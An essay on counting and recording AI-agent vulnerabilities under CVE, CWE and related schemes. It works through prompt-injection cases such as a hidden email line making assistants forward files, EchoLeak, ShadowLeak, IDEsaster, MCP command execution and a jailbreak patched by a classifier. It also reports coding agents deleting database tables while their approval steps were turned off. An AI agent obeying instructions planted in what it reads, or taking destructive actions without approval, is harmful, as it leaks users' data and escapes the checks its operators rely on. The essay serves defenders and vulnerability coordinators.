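
### Ten assistants and one hidden line

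Suppose ten suppliers each sell an email assistant, and hiding an instruction in a message works as an attack on all ten. Five of the assistants run on model A, three on model B and two on model C. Four of the ten use the same open-source component for handling mail. It puts each message into the prompt, leaves the send function enabled, and has no setting to make the assistant ask before sending. The other six suppliers wrote their own code, which behaves in much the same way, and each could fix its product independently.

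Under CVE's rules, the component gets one number, which its four products share, and the six other products get one each. That makes seven. Other units give different totals:

| Unit | Count | What a defender can do with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | 1 | Test every agent against it and write detections | Which products are affected or repaired |
| Model | 3 | Avoid or replace a model that obeys such lines | What each assistant has permission to do |
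| CVE's rules | 7 | Find the faulty component or product and update it | That all seven records concern one attack |
| Product | 10 | Look up each assistant the office owns | That one update to the component repairs four |
| Wording | No limit | Block messages that contain it | The next wording |

The most useful count depends on the defender's job. An administrator securing one assistant needs a count by product or component, because those are what the administrator can update. An agent tester would find seven records repetitive and would prefer one good description of the technique to try on all ten products. A company choosing a model for its own agent may care most about the difference between A, B and C. A count by wording is the least useful, although a mail filter could use a list of recent wordings for a few days.

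Seven identifiers are also hard for customers to use. A customer of one of the four suppliers may never have heard of the mail component, so the shared record helps only if it lists the finished products or the customer's inventory lists their components.

Small changes to the facts alter the total. Suppose the component does have a setting that makes the assistant ask before it sends anything, and the four suppliers left it off. The component can then be used securely, so each of the four has made its own mistake and must get its own number under the fifth step. The total rises to ten, although the attack is the same. If one of the six independent suppliers also has separate faults in two connectors, the total rises to eleven.

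Older guidance gives different counts. NVD's *CNAs and CVE Counting* gives each product affected through the same code a potential number, which would make ten in the original example and contradicts the current rule. The CVE Program's 2018 rules excluded flaws that existed only in an online service, so the total would have been zero if all ten assistants were hosted services. Anyone comparing yearly counts of "AI vulnerabilities" should therefore check what was counted, since a tenfold rise could come from a change in what counts as one vulnerability.

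### Whether a shared model is shared code

Five of the assistants run on model A. If the model is shared vulnerable code, those five should get one identifier, and the whole case needs three identifiers instead of seven.

The current rules don't define "vulnerable code". HSSEDI defined a codebase as a software component that products share, and a model fits that description well enough. But HSSEDI also distinguished an executable file, which contains instructions for a computer, from a data file, which means nothing until a program parses it. By that distinction, a file of model weights is data. That doesn't rule out a CVE number, since the 2018 rules allowed them for file formats and data encodings.

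The shared-code rule rests on HSSEDI's reasoning that when two products contain the same faulty library, the root issue is a single vulnerability even though it shows up in several places. One repair to the library works for every product that uses it. The five assistants that send their prompts to the same copy of model A are in a similar position, because the model's developer could change the behaviour of all five by retraining it once.

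However, many suppliers alter a model before they use it. They may fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples, which can change weights throughout the file. A CNA can compare the source code of two products to see whether both contain the faulty function, but it has no comparable way to find the weights that make model A obey a hidden line and check whether they survive in a fine-tuned copy. In 2016 the CVE team's rule of thumb was to spend five minutes looking for each missing piece of information. Experiments on two versions of a model would take far longer and might not give an answer. The CNA would remain uncertain about shared code, and the rules would then favour separate numbers. Each supplier that fine-tuned the model would get its own number, while those that left it unchanged would share one.

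Counting by model would also produce false alarms. Suppose an eleventh assistant runs on model A and can read mail but can't send anything. The hidden line may spoil its summaries, but it can't make the assistant forward confidential files. A scanner that matched products to a record for model A would still flag this assistant alongside the other five. The scanner would also keep flagging an assistant after its supplier had added an approval step, because the model would be the same.

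One record for each faulty application seems the better reading, because the CVE Program recommends treating interdependent conditions as one vulnerability. Its example is a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of its allotted memory) that occurs only when an integer overflow has first produced a wrong number. The comparison is imperfect, since the unguarded send function doesn't result from the model's mistake, but the theft still needs both a model that obeys the line and an application that lets it act. A CNA would have some reason to number the models and the applications separately, because the supplier can add an approval step without changing the model, and the developer can retrain the model without changing the application. That would give three records for the models and seven for the applications.

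The rule about using another product's functionality fits models better than the rule about shared code, because an assistant uses a model's functionality. The CNA has to ask whether the assistant could use the model securely. In the case of file theft, it could, since the supplier can withhold the send function or require approval before it runs. Each vulnerable implementation must then have its own identifier. The mail component is one implementation and the six suppliers' own code makes six more, so the total is again seven.

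The answer changes if the attacker has a different goal. Suppose the hidden line tells the assistant to leave a certain invoice out of the morning summary, and a CNA accepts this as harm to integrity. An assistant can't summarise mail without reading it, so no approval step or narrower permission would help. If current models offer no secure way to summarise a stranger's text, the rule requires one number for each model's summarising functionality, however many products use it. With three models, that makes three numbers. The same technique used on the same ten products could therefore produce seven records for one attack and three for the other, depending on whether an application's limits can prevent the harm.

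### Numbers for flaws in a design

Models A, B and C all obey the line because none of them reliably separates data from instructions. A single CVE number covering all three might therefore be reasonable. CVE has assigned numbers to problems in shared designs before, though those cases are only partly comparable to language models.

Researchers disclosed Spectre in January 2018. It exploits speculative execution, in which a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts on the work early. Wrong guesses leave traces from which an attacker can infer secret data. Intel, AMD and Arm design their chips separately, but chips from all three were susceptible. Spectre received two numbers, CVE-2017-5753 and CVE-2017-5715, for two ways of misdirecting the guesses. Each number covers chips from all three companies, whereas a strict count by separate designs would have produced more numbers.

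CVE-2023-44487 is the number for HTTP/2 Rapid Reset. HTTP/2 is a protocol that browsers and web servers use to exchange pages, and it lets a client cancel requests. An attacker can open and cancel requests fast enough to overload the server without exceeding its limit on open requests. The record names the protocol, and suppliers of many unrelated servers published fixes under that number. But the maintainers of the Go programming language gave their HTTP/2 code a second number, CVE-2023-39325, so a defender who tracks the attack needs both.

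Trojan Source, CVE-2021-42574, is closest to the hidden line in the email. Unicode, the standard for representing the world's writing systems, includes invisible characters that switch text between left-to-right and right-to-left. An attacker can place them in a program so that the code a human reviewer sees differs from the code the computer runs. The CVE record attributes the problem to the Unicode specification. The Unicode Consortium objected, describing it instead as an issue that arises in applications that handle international text, and the record is marked "disputed". Most of the fixes were made in compilers and code editors, which began to warn about the characters.

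These cases show that CVE can assign one number to a problem that crosses suppliers and codebases. All of them predate version 4.0 of the rules, but the 2018 rules already contained the test for protocols and standards. Under that test, each affected codebase was supposed to get its own number if the protocol could be used without being vulnerable. A web server can limit rapid cancellations and still support HTTP/2, so the test seems to have favoured separate numbers for Rapid Reset. But a single number was useful, because dozens of suppliers had to respond at the same time and their customers needed to know that they all meant the same attack.

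A single number for prompt injection would have the same appeal, but there is less for it to refer to. HTTP/2 and Unicode have published specifications, each maintained by a responsible organisation, whereas no specification requires language models to follow instructions from untrusted sources. Spectre is a better precedent on this point, since chip companies had adopted speculative execution without a common standard. But Spectre's numbers referred to two fairly precise mechanisms, and the chip and operating system makers had definite mitigations to publish under each. "Language models follow instructions in untrusted text" covers many mechanisms. A number for one narrow method, such as a particular way of hiding instructions in invisible characters that several models decode and follow, would be easier to defend.

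The CERT Coordination Center avoids this difficulty in its own numbering because its notes can describe a class directly. VU#425163, published in 2020, covers all classifiers trained by gradient descent, whoever built them. In 2025 the centre published VU#667211, which describes two jailbreak techniques that worked on chatbots from several competing companies. Counting by technique would give two identifiers, and counting by product would give one per chatbot, if a CNA accepted a jailbreak as a vulnerability at all. The centre used one number for both techniques and all the chatbots, and could list the suppliers' responses under it.

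This arrangement suits the ten assistants fairly well. One note could describe the hidden line, list all ten products and record each supplier's response, with links to the seven CVE records. AVE, a separate catalogue for attacks on agents, also gives each class one record. But like any identifier outside CVE, the note would reach scanners only through its links to CVE records.

### Twenty-four numbers for AI coding tools

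Over six months, security researcher Ari Marzouk found more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI-powered integrated development environments (IDEs) and named the collection IDEsaster (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate IDE features and could leak data or run an attacker's code. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed.dev and Cline. By December 2025, 24 of the vulnerabilities had CVE identifiers.

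Marzouk told the publication that the most surprising finding was that "multiple universal attack chains" had affected every AI IDE tested. Counting the findings in those chains by technique would therefore give a total much lower than 24. The reported totals don't show how many of the 24 belong to those chains, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio of identifiers to techniques.

CVE's rules can still justify separate numbers. Although several of these products, including Cursor and Windsurf, derive from the same open-source editor, Visual Studio Code, the attacks used editor features that were working normally. The difference was that an agent could now operate those features after reading a stranger's text. Each supplier could restrict its own agent without altering the editor, so the flaws were independently fixable. Where two products did share the faulty agent code, they should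 have shared a number.

This method works well for a developer who uses only Cursor, because the relevant records mention Cursor and the developer can ignore the rest. Someone building a new coding agent would learn more from the pattern, so the name IDEsaster is more useful to them than any of the 24 numbers. People also remember the names Spectre and Trojan Source more easily than their identifiers. Such a name informally identifies a class, but no rules govern what it covers, and a scanner can't rely on it to find every related record.

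### One root cause or ten flaws in MCP

The sharpest disagreement about how many identifiers to assign concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic created for connecting agents to tools and data. In one connection method, called STDIO, the connecting software runs a command that starts the tool as a separate program on the same computer. An attacker who can influence that command, perhaps through a web form or prompt injection, may be able to run other programs on the computer.

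OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes this as one critical vulnerability at the core of MCP. The company made more than 30 disclosures to individual projects and sorted the attacks into four families. It announced "10 CVEs", with more to come. Its table has ten rows but only nine distinct CVE numbers, because two different products, Bisheng and Jaaz, both appear under CVE-2026-33224. If the products share vulnerable code, one number is correct. Otherwise, one of the entries is a mistake.

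OX also estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable. According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the researchers extrapolated this figure from about 7,000 servers they found on public addresses. Individual servers don't add to the number of CVE records, but the estimate indicates how many owners might need to find out whether a record applies to them.

Most of the ten rows are not behavioural attacks. In eight of them, the attacker enters a command through a user interface, changes a configuration or interferes with a connection, without having to mislead a model. OX Security labels only the Windsurf entry as prompt injection, and the Upsonic entry concerns a list of approved commands that an attacker could bypass. It would therefore be inaccurate to cite the dispute as ten CVE numbers for prompt injection. It is still a good test of the counting rules, because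 it is about whether to assign a number to a shared design or to the products that adopt it.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol and, according to OX, called the behaviour "expected". flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes a fuller reply, sent after OX contacted the company on 7 January 2026. In it, Anthropic described running the command as an explicit part of how STDIO servers work and added that "this design does represent a secure default". The developers of FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, also replied that they didn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability. LangChain, whose software many developers use to build agents, said the application's author was responsible for checking untrusted input. The Hacker News (2026) called the weakness "by design", and both sides agree on that point.

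Under CVE's rules, the count depends on what the common cause is. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* places it in Anthropic's MCP software development kit (SDK) in one sentence and in the MCP protocol in the next. An SDK is code that developers include in their own products, and if that code is vulnerable, those products must share a number. Anthropic's SDKs exist in several programming languages, including Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust, so each separate codebase might get its own number. If the cause is the protocol, which is a specification, the CNA has to ask whether developers can use it securely.

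The evidence suggests that developers can use MCP safely. OX advises them to keep untrusted input away from the command, or to let users choose only from a preset list of trusted commands. According to the security firm Cantina, the MCP project warns in its own guidance that setting up a local server risks arbitrary code execution, and calls for explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing (confining the program to limit the damage it can do). If those precautions work, the CVE rules require a separate number for each implementation that omits them. It would then be right to assign separate numbers, as with OX's nine, rather than a single number for MCP.

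OX replies that Anthropic could restrict the commands in its official SDKs and protect every project that depends on them, without waiting for hundreds of developers to make the same repair. This is a strong argument for changing the SDKs, although the Upsonic case shows that a list of approved commands can fail too. It is a weaker argument for assigning a single identifier. Many flaws would disappear if a supplier removed a risky function, but a product that calls the function safely isn't vulnerable, and a single record for the SDKs would flag it anyway.

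The total could also depend on what officially counts as a vulnerability. A security policy published under the Model Context Protocol name refers to a list of intentional behaviours that don't qualify. It also says that many MCP vulnerabilities stem from patterns or specification-level behaviour that several SDKs implement in the same way. The maintainers who receive a report are supposed to work out with the other teams which SDKs it affects. This coordination makes sense however many identifiers they settle on, since a shared design can produce the same flaw in four codebases even when the CVE rules require four records.

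The number of separate records may grow. In the opinion piece *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that the MCP revision released on 28 July 2026 moved security enforcement from the protocol to developers and their endpoints. If Kale is right, suppliers now make more of the decisions that determine whether their MCP products are safe. Each supplier that gets one wrong will have its own vulnerable implementation, and a CNA will have less reason to assign an identifier to the protocol itself.

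A later set of MCP flaws shows how identifiers are assigned when nobody disputes that the products need fixing. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang each fixed the same type of flaw in their own MCP servers. The servers sent requests to addresses supplied by an agent without checking where they led, so anyone who steered the agent could make a server contact internal systems. Google's flaw is CVE-2026-14540 and affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of its MCP Toolbox for Databases.

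Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who reported all five, had predicted in May that teams with no code or owner in common would make this mistake. CWE already has an entry for this recurring weakness, CWE-918, server-side request forgery. JPMorgan's server started as a copy of an Amazon project, but by Mohiuddin's account the original never fetched an address that a caller supplied, so it lacked the vulnerable code. A CVE record for JPMorgan's server should therefore leave out the Amazon project, even though the two are related.

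## Recording a flaw that has no affected version and no patch

A scanner can compare the version range in the CVE record for Google's MCP Toolbox with the copies a company has installed, but the supplier of the email assistant may have no version numbers to give. If the assistant runs on the supplier's own servers, customers use whatever the supplier last deployed and cannot install or postpone a patch.

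The CVE Program's rules let a CNA identify an affected product by details such as its supplier, name, versions and dates. Each product has a status of affected, unaffected or unknown, and the record should also give the fixed versions. Many tools match these details to a company's inventory through Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a standard format for writing a product's supplier, name and version as one line of text. A tool also needs the version so that it can stop flagging a machine after an update.

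### What CVE requires and what people assume

Under rule 4.2.7, in place since version 4.0, the lack of a patch doesn't prevent a CNA from assigning a number. If a fix appears later, the CNA should update the record.

Hosted services are now eligible too. The 2018 rules excluded them. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that a 2019 change allowed a CVE number for a cloud flaw if it "requires customer or peer action to resolve". For several years afterwards, Microsoft almost always reserved cloud CVE numbers for flaws that needed action from customers or the industry. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced a different practice, a month after version 4.0 of the rules appeared. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft would now assign numbers to cloud flaws even when users needed to take no action.

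Customers' policies have been slower to change. A company that sets a repair deadline for every CVE number cannot meet it when the supplier controls the repair or when no repair exists. It could let staff close such items with a note from the supplier, which would require no change to CVE.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the closest real case to the email assistant. Microsoft 365 Copilot can search an organisation's mail and documents. The firm Aim Security found that an outsider could send an email whose text Copilot would later retrieve and follow as instructions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Copilot then gathered data from outside that email and encoded it in an outgoing request that the attacker could observe. The victim did not have to click anything.

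Microsoft repaired its servers in May 2025, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), and published the CVE record on 11 June, when customers had nothing to patch. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and users needed to do nothing further.

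The record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, lists the product as Microsoft 365 Copilot. The version field contains only a hyphen, and the record gives no fixed version. The CPE line has a wildcard in place of a version, so it matches every version of Copilot. The status is still "affected", although Microsoft last revised its part of the record in February 2026, nine months after the repair.

Only two details in Microsoft's entry indicate a repair. The link to its advisory is labelled "patch", and one of the optional codes at the end of the severity string stands for an official fix. The NVD's version of the record omits both. A tool that relied on the NVD would therefore show the product as affected in every version, with no sign of a repair.

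The record does have the "exclusively-hosted-service" tag, which a tool could use to keep EchoLeak off a list of machines to patch. But the tag only describes where the product runs, so an unrepaired flaw in a hosted service would have it too. A later record for a Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-59252, which GCVE (2025) also reproduces, has the same tag and hyphen.

How well a CVE record describes a hosted repair depends partly on how the supplier fills in the form. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, a machine-readable advisory for another Copilot flaw, lists the product as "fixed" and explains that Microsoft issued the number for transparency. Suppliers can therefore publish the status of a hosted repair in machine-readable form. EchoLeak's CVE record could have done much the same with a date, since the rules allow dates and Proofpoint's record for its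 email filter had already used one. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025), an entry in another vulnerability database, lists the affected versions as those "prior to the fix released in May 2025".

EchoLeak shows that CVE can record a behavioural attack on a hosted agent, though the record may be of little use to a scanner. People can still use it to refer to the flaw by number and ask the supplier about it. The record omits what Microsoft changed, so they would have good reason to ask. Microsoft may have made Copilot less likely to obey the email, or closed the route by which the data left. Closing the route would also stop differently worded emails that relied on it.

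### What a date or version leaves out

A record for a hosted service needs the date the service became vulnerable and the date the supplier fixed it, because customers may want to know whether they lost data before the repair. Even the second date can be unclear. In ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, a crafted email made the agent send data from a user's inbox to an attacker's address. Researchers reported it in June 2025, OpenAI fixed it in early August, and the acknowledgement that it was resolved came in September. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request left from the service's own servers, so the theft might not appear in the customer's logs. Exact dates would tell customers when their data was at risk, but only the supplier might have evidence of a theft.

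A version number is also less informative for an agent than for most software. An assistant's behaviour depends on its standing instructions from the supplier, the tools it can use and whatever else is in the prompt, and the supplier can rewrite those instructions without releasing a new version. Even an agent that users install may depend on a model that runs elsewhere. The version of Claude Code on a developer's computer identifies the program, but Anthropic can change the model behind it separately. The record for Claude Code's faulty list of safe commands works well because that list was part of the installed program.

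Customers' settings also make such a flaw harder to record. According to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, Microsoft offers controls that stop Copilot from processing external email or reading messages with certain sensitivity labels, although they may make it less useful. Two companies using the same Copilot on the same day could therefore differ in their exposure to a new attack like EchoLeak. A supplier can describe the relevant settings in a record, but only the customer knows which ones it chose.

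### An early thought experiment

Spring and colleagues anticipated many of these difficulties in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. They asked whether gradient descent should have a CVE number, and whether a trained model should. Their example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that stopped two image-recognition models, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, from detecting the person wearing it. They called the imaginary record "CVE-tee".

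A downloadable model has a defined version to enter in the affected-version field, and it may stay in use for years, as YOLOv2 had since 2016. But tracking all of a model's derivatives would have been difficult. Faster R-CNN already existed in several forms, including the original in one programming language, a later release in another, and other people's versions for different frameworks. Suppliers also rarely disclosed which models their products contained, so a company could own a vulnerable product and have no way to match it to CVE-tee. Spring and colleagues thought CVE numbers for algorithms might have no operational effect for this reason.

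They expected repairs to be just as difficult. In their terms, a fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, while a mitigation reduces the harm but leaves the vulnerable part in place. Every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every machine-learning system would have been released with open CVE records. They did not think this was necessarily bad, since people who saw the records would know to be careful about where they used the models. Most of the possible mitigations for CVE-tee were outside the model. For instance, a site could require a uniform or install infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed shirt.

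The record for CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID, suggests that better training could count as a repair. Apple addressed the flaw by "improving Face ID machine learning models". It gave no details, but Face ID is part of the software on Apple's devices, so customers could receive the better models in an ordinary update. Many models therefore lack a version because of how suppliers deliver and label them, and a supplier could solve much of this problem by giving each hosted release a permanent name.

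Spring and colleagues also suggested that a classifier's security policy might be an acceptable error rate, which an attacker violates by supplying inputs that would otherwise be rare. They warned that security analysts can find such policies hard to reason about. Agents make this problem more common because their behaviour varies between tries.

### Attacks that work only some of the time

Suppose the hidden line in the email makes the assistant forward files in 5% of tries, and that each try is independent. A researcher who tries the attack 20 times then has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing every try fail and wrongly concluding that the assistant is safe.

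The same arithmetic applies after a repair. If the supplier changed nothing at all, 20 clean tries would still happen 36% of the time. To have only a 5% chance of being fooled in this way, a tester needs 59 clean tries. Lower success rates require far more:

| True success rate | Chance of seeing the attack work in 20 tries | Clean tries needed to rule out that rate with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
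| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

A low success rate may not protect a large company. If the attack works 5% of the time, an attacker who sends the email to 100 employees with the same assistant has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. If a repair reduces the rate to 1%, the attacker needs about 300 recipients for a 95% chance, and sending that many emails costs little.

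These figures depend on the tries being independent, which they often aren't. If a tester sets the model to choose its most likely output every time, 20 runs of an identical prompt may amount to little more than one try. Varying the other messages in the inbox would make the test more informative. The supplier may also update the model partway through, in which case the tester has averaged results from two different systems.

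A useful record would state the model, the date of the test, the relevant settings (including the tools the agent could use), the number of attempts and how many succeeded. For the email assistant, this might read: "Model A as served on 3 March; default permissions, no approval before sending; inbox of 40 messages; files forwarded in 10 of 200 attempts." The record should also define success, because drafting an email with the stolen files is different from sending it. Ten successes in 200 attempts are consistent with a true rate between about 2.5% and 9%, so even this fairly large test leaves the rate quite uncertain.

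The CVE rules don't require any of these figures, but a CNA could put them in the description or in a linked advisory today. The supplier needs the exact wording of the email for retesting but could keep it private, because publishing it would give attackers a working example. Requiring the other details would be reasonable only where an attack's success varies between runs. If the assistant has no approval step because its code is missing a check, a developer can find and test that flaw without running the model hundreds of times.

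### Repairs that work most of the time

In June 2026, Anthropic had to respond to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5. Prompted this way, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model produces. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases.

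That figure covers one technique. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts or explain how much it varied the wording, so outsiders can't work out the margin of error or predict how the classifier would handle a different approach. Anthropic adds that in the few remaining cases, the model's answer may be too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, a side effect that a status of "fixed" wouldn't show.

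Some commentary has made the evidence sound stronger than it does in Anthropic's post. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, independently verified the 99% figure. The post says only that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

The remaining 1% could mean two different things. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the classifier reliably misses a few phrasings, repeating a blocked prompt won't help, but anyone who finds one of those phrasings can use it every time. A record should include which of these the tester observed, if known.

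The name "Claude Fable 5" also referred to one combination of model and safeguards on 9 June and another on 1 July, so a record would need dates to distinguish them. None of CVE's three statuses means "mostly repaired". The Amazon technique would probably not qualify for a CVE number anyway, because the safeguards look like an inherently imperfect mitigation. But a supplier that protected the email assistant with a similar classifier would have the same problem recording a partial repair. It could publish a target before testing, such as fewer than one success in 1,000 attempts across many rewordings, and describe the result as a mitigation.

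Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, goes further and argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Vassilev is a scientist at NIST, and the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. The main proof has four steps:

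1. Treat a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it.
2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence.
3. Choose a number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n". There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
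4. If the checker could verify this statement for some prompt, a short program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found one, then output that prompt. For large n, the search program would itself be shorter than n, which contradicts the statement it had just verified.

The proof therefore shows that the checker can't verify some true statements about forbidden prompts. These statements concern the length of the shortest program that could produce a prompt, which a guardrail doesn't need to know to block the prompt. For example, a mail filter can reject a message because it contains a web address, however complicated the message is. Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompt will always get past the guardrails, but the proof doesn't connect the unprovable statements to the decision to block, as that conclusion requires. A filter that rejected every message would stop every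 attack, so any real limit must depend on the need to let ordinary requests through, which this proof doesn't use.

A second theorem extends the result to real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. There are finitely many such prompts, so a complete list of the hostile ones could exist in principle, but Vassilev points out that nobody has the resources to test them all.

The practical advice is sound even if the theorem doesn't establish it. Vassilev describes attackers hiding requests in poetry, role play and pictures made of text characters, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. NIST's summary of the paper recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev also notes that the proof gives attackers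 no method for constructing attacks, and that new rules can defeat prompts that worked before. A supplier could therefore honestly close the record for one technique, as long as nobody took this to mean that the supplier had dealt with prompt injection as a whole.

Limiting the damage also gives a firmer basis for closing the record. If the supplier removes the assistant's ability to send mail outside the company, the email cannot make it do so, however it is worded. A tester can confirm the restriction without estimating how often the model follows instructions from strangers.

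### Agentic posture vulnerabilities

Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, base a new kind of record on this idea. They propose recording the combination of permissions, tools and settings that makes a harmful action possible, whatever prompt or task might lead to it. They call this an agentic posture vulnerability (APV), and it must meet four conditions:

1. The combination lasts beyond a single event.
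2. It applies to at least one kind of task that the organisation approves or routinely expects.
3. The agent can cause a consequential effect.
4. That effect goes beyond what the agent had authority to do, or lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence for anyone to trace and govern it properly.

In one example, three developers had turned off the approval step in their coding agents because it slowed them down. Their development environments also contained credentials that could reach production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents issued DROP TABLE, which deletes a database table and its contents. Each table was a temporary one that the developer had just created and meant to rebuild. The developers had authorised the work, and the company lost no production data.

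The company didn't treat the commands as security incidents, which seems right. But nothing in the setup would have distinguished a temporary table from the customer database before the agent deleted it. An alert for DROP TABLE would catch a repeat of that command but might miss a different destructive one. Salomon and colleagues therefore define the vulnerability as the combination of disabled approvals and production access, which existed before either command and remained afterwards.

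The case involves no attacker, so APVs cover more than behavioural attacks. An attacker could exploit the same combination with a hidden instruction, but the agent could also trigger it by mistake.

The minimum record has eight fields. Several would be familiar from any internal ticket: an identifier and category, the evidence, an owner and current status, and the planned remedy. The others are more specific to agents. One gives the period of exposure and the agents, credentials and systems involved. Another gives the basis for judging what the agent was allowed to do, including any ambiguity. A third describes what the agent can cause and which control is missing. The last contains the evidence for closure.

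In the database case, the proposed remedy is to make production access read-only by default, grant more access only when a task needs it, and require separate authorisation before an agent changes the structure of a production database. To close the record, the company would retest all three setups and confirm that the agents can no longer make such changes without that authorisation. A month without a DROP TABLE command would not be enough. The retest is a better test than seeing an agent resist a hostile email 20 times, because it directly tests the limit on the agent's authority. It still depends on finding every route to the database, which Salomon and colleagues admit can be difficult when agents discover new credentials or delegate work to other agents.

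An APV record can also be closed because somebody has accepted the risk for a set period, with a named owner and a review date. This is normal in risk management, but it means a system can still be exposed after its record is closed, so anyone counting closed records should count accepted risks separately.

The evidence for the proposal is thin. It comes from a position paper whose only case is drawn from confidential records that nobody else can examine. All three authors work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents and could benefit if companies adopt the idea. They acknowledge that APVs are not a new type of underlying risk, and that the boundary with an ordinary control deficiency is partly a matter of judgement. They also propose ways to test the framework, such as checking whether one reduction in authority prevents more kinds of risky action than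 a rule aimed at one command, but they don't report any results.

### A public number or an internal ticket

An APV record needs a stable identifier, but it doesn't have to be public, so an internal ticket is enough. The completed record would list a company's agents, credentials and weak points, which would help an attacker far more than it would help another company. No scanner elsewhere could match the record to anything, since it describes one organisation's arrangement. An internal ticket is also consistent with CVE's rules, under which a well-documented change by an authorised user should not count as a vulnerability.

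Salomon and colleagues accept that product defects should still receive CVE numbers and patches. Their examples are the Claude Code flaw and CVE-2025-55012, a similar flaw in the Zed code editor, both of which had affected versions and fixes. They don't ask for CVE numbers for APVs, and they call their title, which suggests otherwise, deliberately rhetorical.

A public record is useful when the same exposure has a cause outside the company. If the coding agent had come with approvals turned off, the supplier would be responsible for an insecure default, and a CVE record could warn every customer. If the developers turned approvals off themselves, other companies could still learn from a public description of the pattern, with the names and credentials removed. In either case, the company's ticket could cite the CVE number for the default or the public name for the pattern, while the list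 of who could delete which database stayed private.

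## Classifying the cause under CWE

A CWE entry could publicly describe a pattern such as disabled approvals combined with production access. CWE entries don't list affected or fixed versions, so people can cite one without deciding whether a hosted assistant is still vulnerable. For this reason, some people think attack classes belong in CWE. In 2020, the CERT Coordination Center analysts who opposed giving gradient descent a CVE number thought something like a CWE entry would suit it better.

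CWE lists mistakes that developers make, whereas an attack class groups things that attackers do. The case for putting attack classes in CWE is still appealing, because neither they nor CWE entries are tied to a product version. But a developer reviewing a design needs to know which precautions might be missing, while a tester needs to know which attacks to try. One list could serve both only if each attack corresponded to one mistake, which is rarely true for agents.

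### Mistakes and attack methods

MITRE catalogues attackers' methods separately, in the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC), and a CVE record can cite a CAPEC attack pattern alongside a CWE weakness. In August 2026, Amazon published a record for a flaw in the shell tool of Strands Agents Tools that let a crafted prompt disable the request for human consent. The record, which GCVE reproduces, lists CWE-1427 as the weakness and CAPEC-248, command injection, as the attack pattern. CWE-1427 has no related CAPEC pattern, so a CNA has to pick the nearest conventional one.

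With SQL injection, the difference between the attack and the mistake it exploits is easy to miss, because people use the name for both and parameterised queries defeat nearly every version of the attack. In the email example, however, several mistakes helped the hidden line succeed, including the unguarded send function and the mixing of a stranger's text with the worker's request. An attacker could also exploit that mixing in several ways, such as white text, invisible characters or a polite request in plain sight.

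CWE's levels of abstraction don't solve this problem. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* distinguishes the levels by how many "dimensions" an entry specifies, such as the faulty behaviour, the affected resource, and the technology or programming language.

| Level | Dimensions specified | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | The most abstract level | CWE-707, improper neutralization |
| Class | One or two | CWE-77, command injection |
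| Base | Two or three | CWE-1427, prompt injection; CWE-78, operating system command injection |
| Variant | Three to five | CWE-95, injection into code that a program evaluates as it runs |

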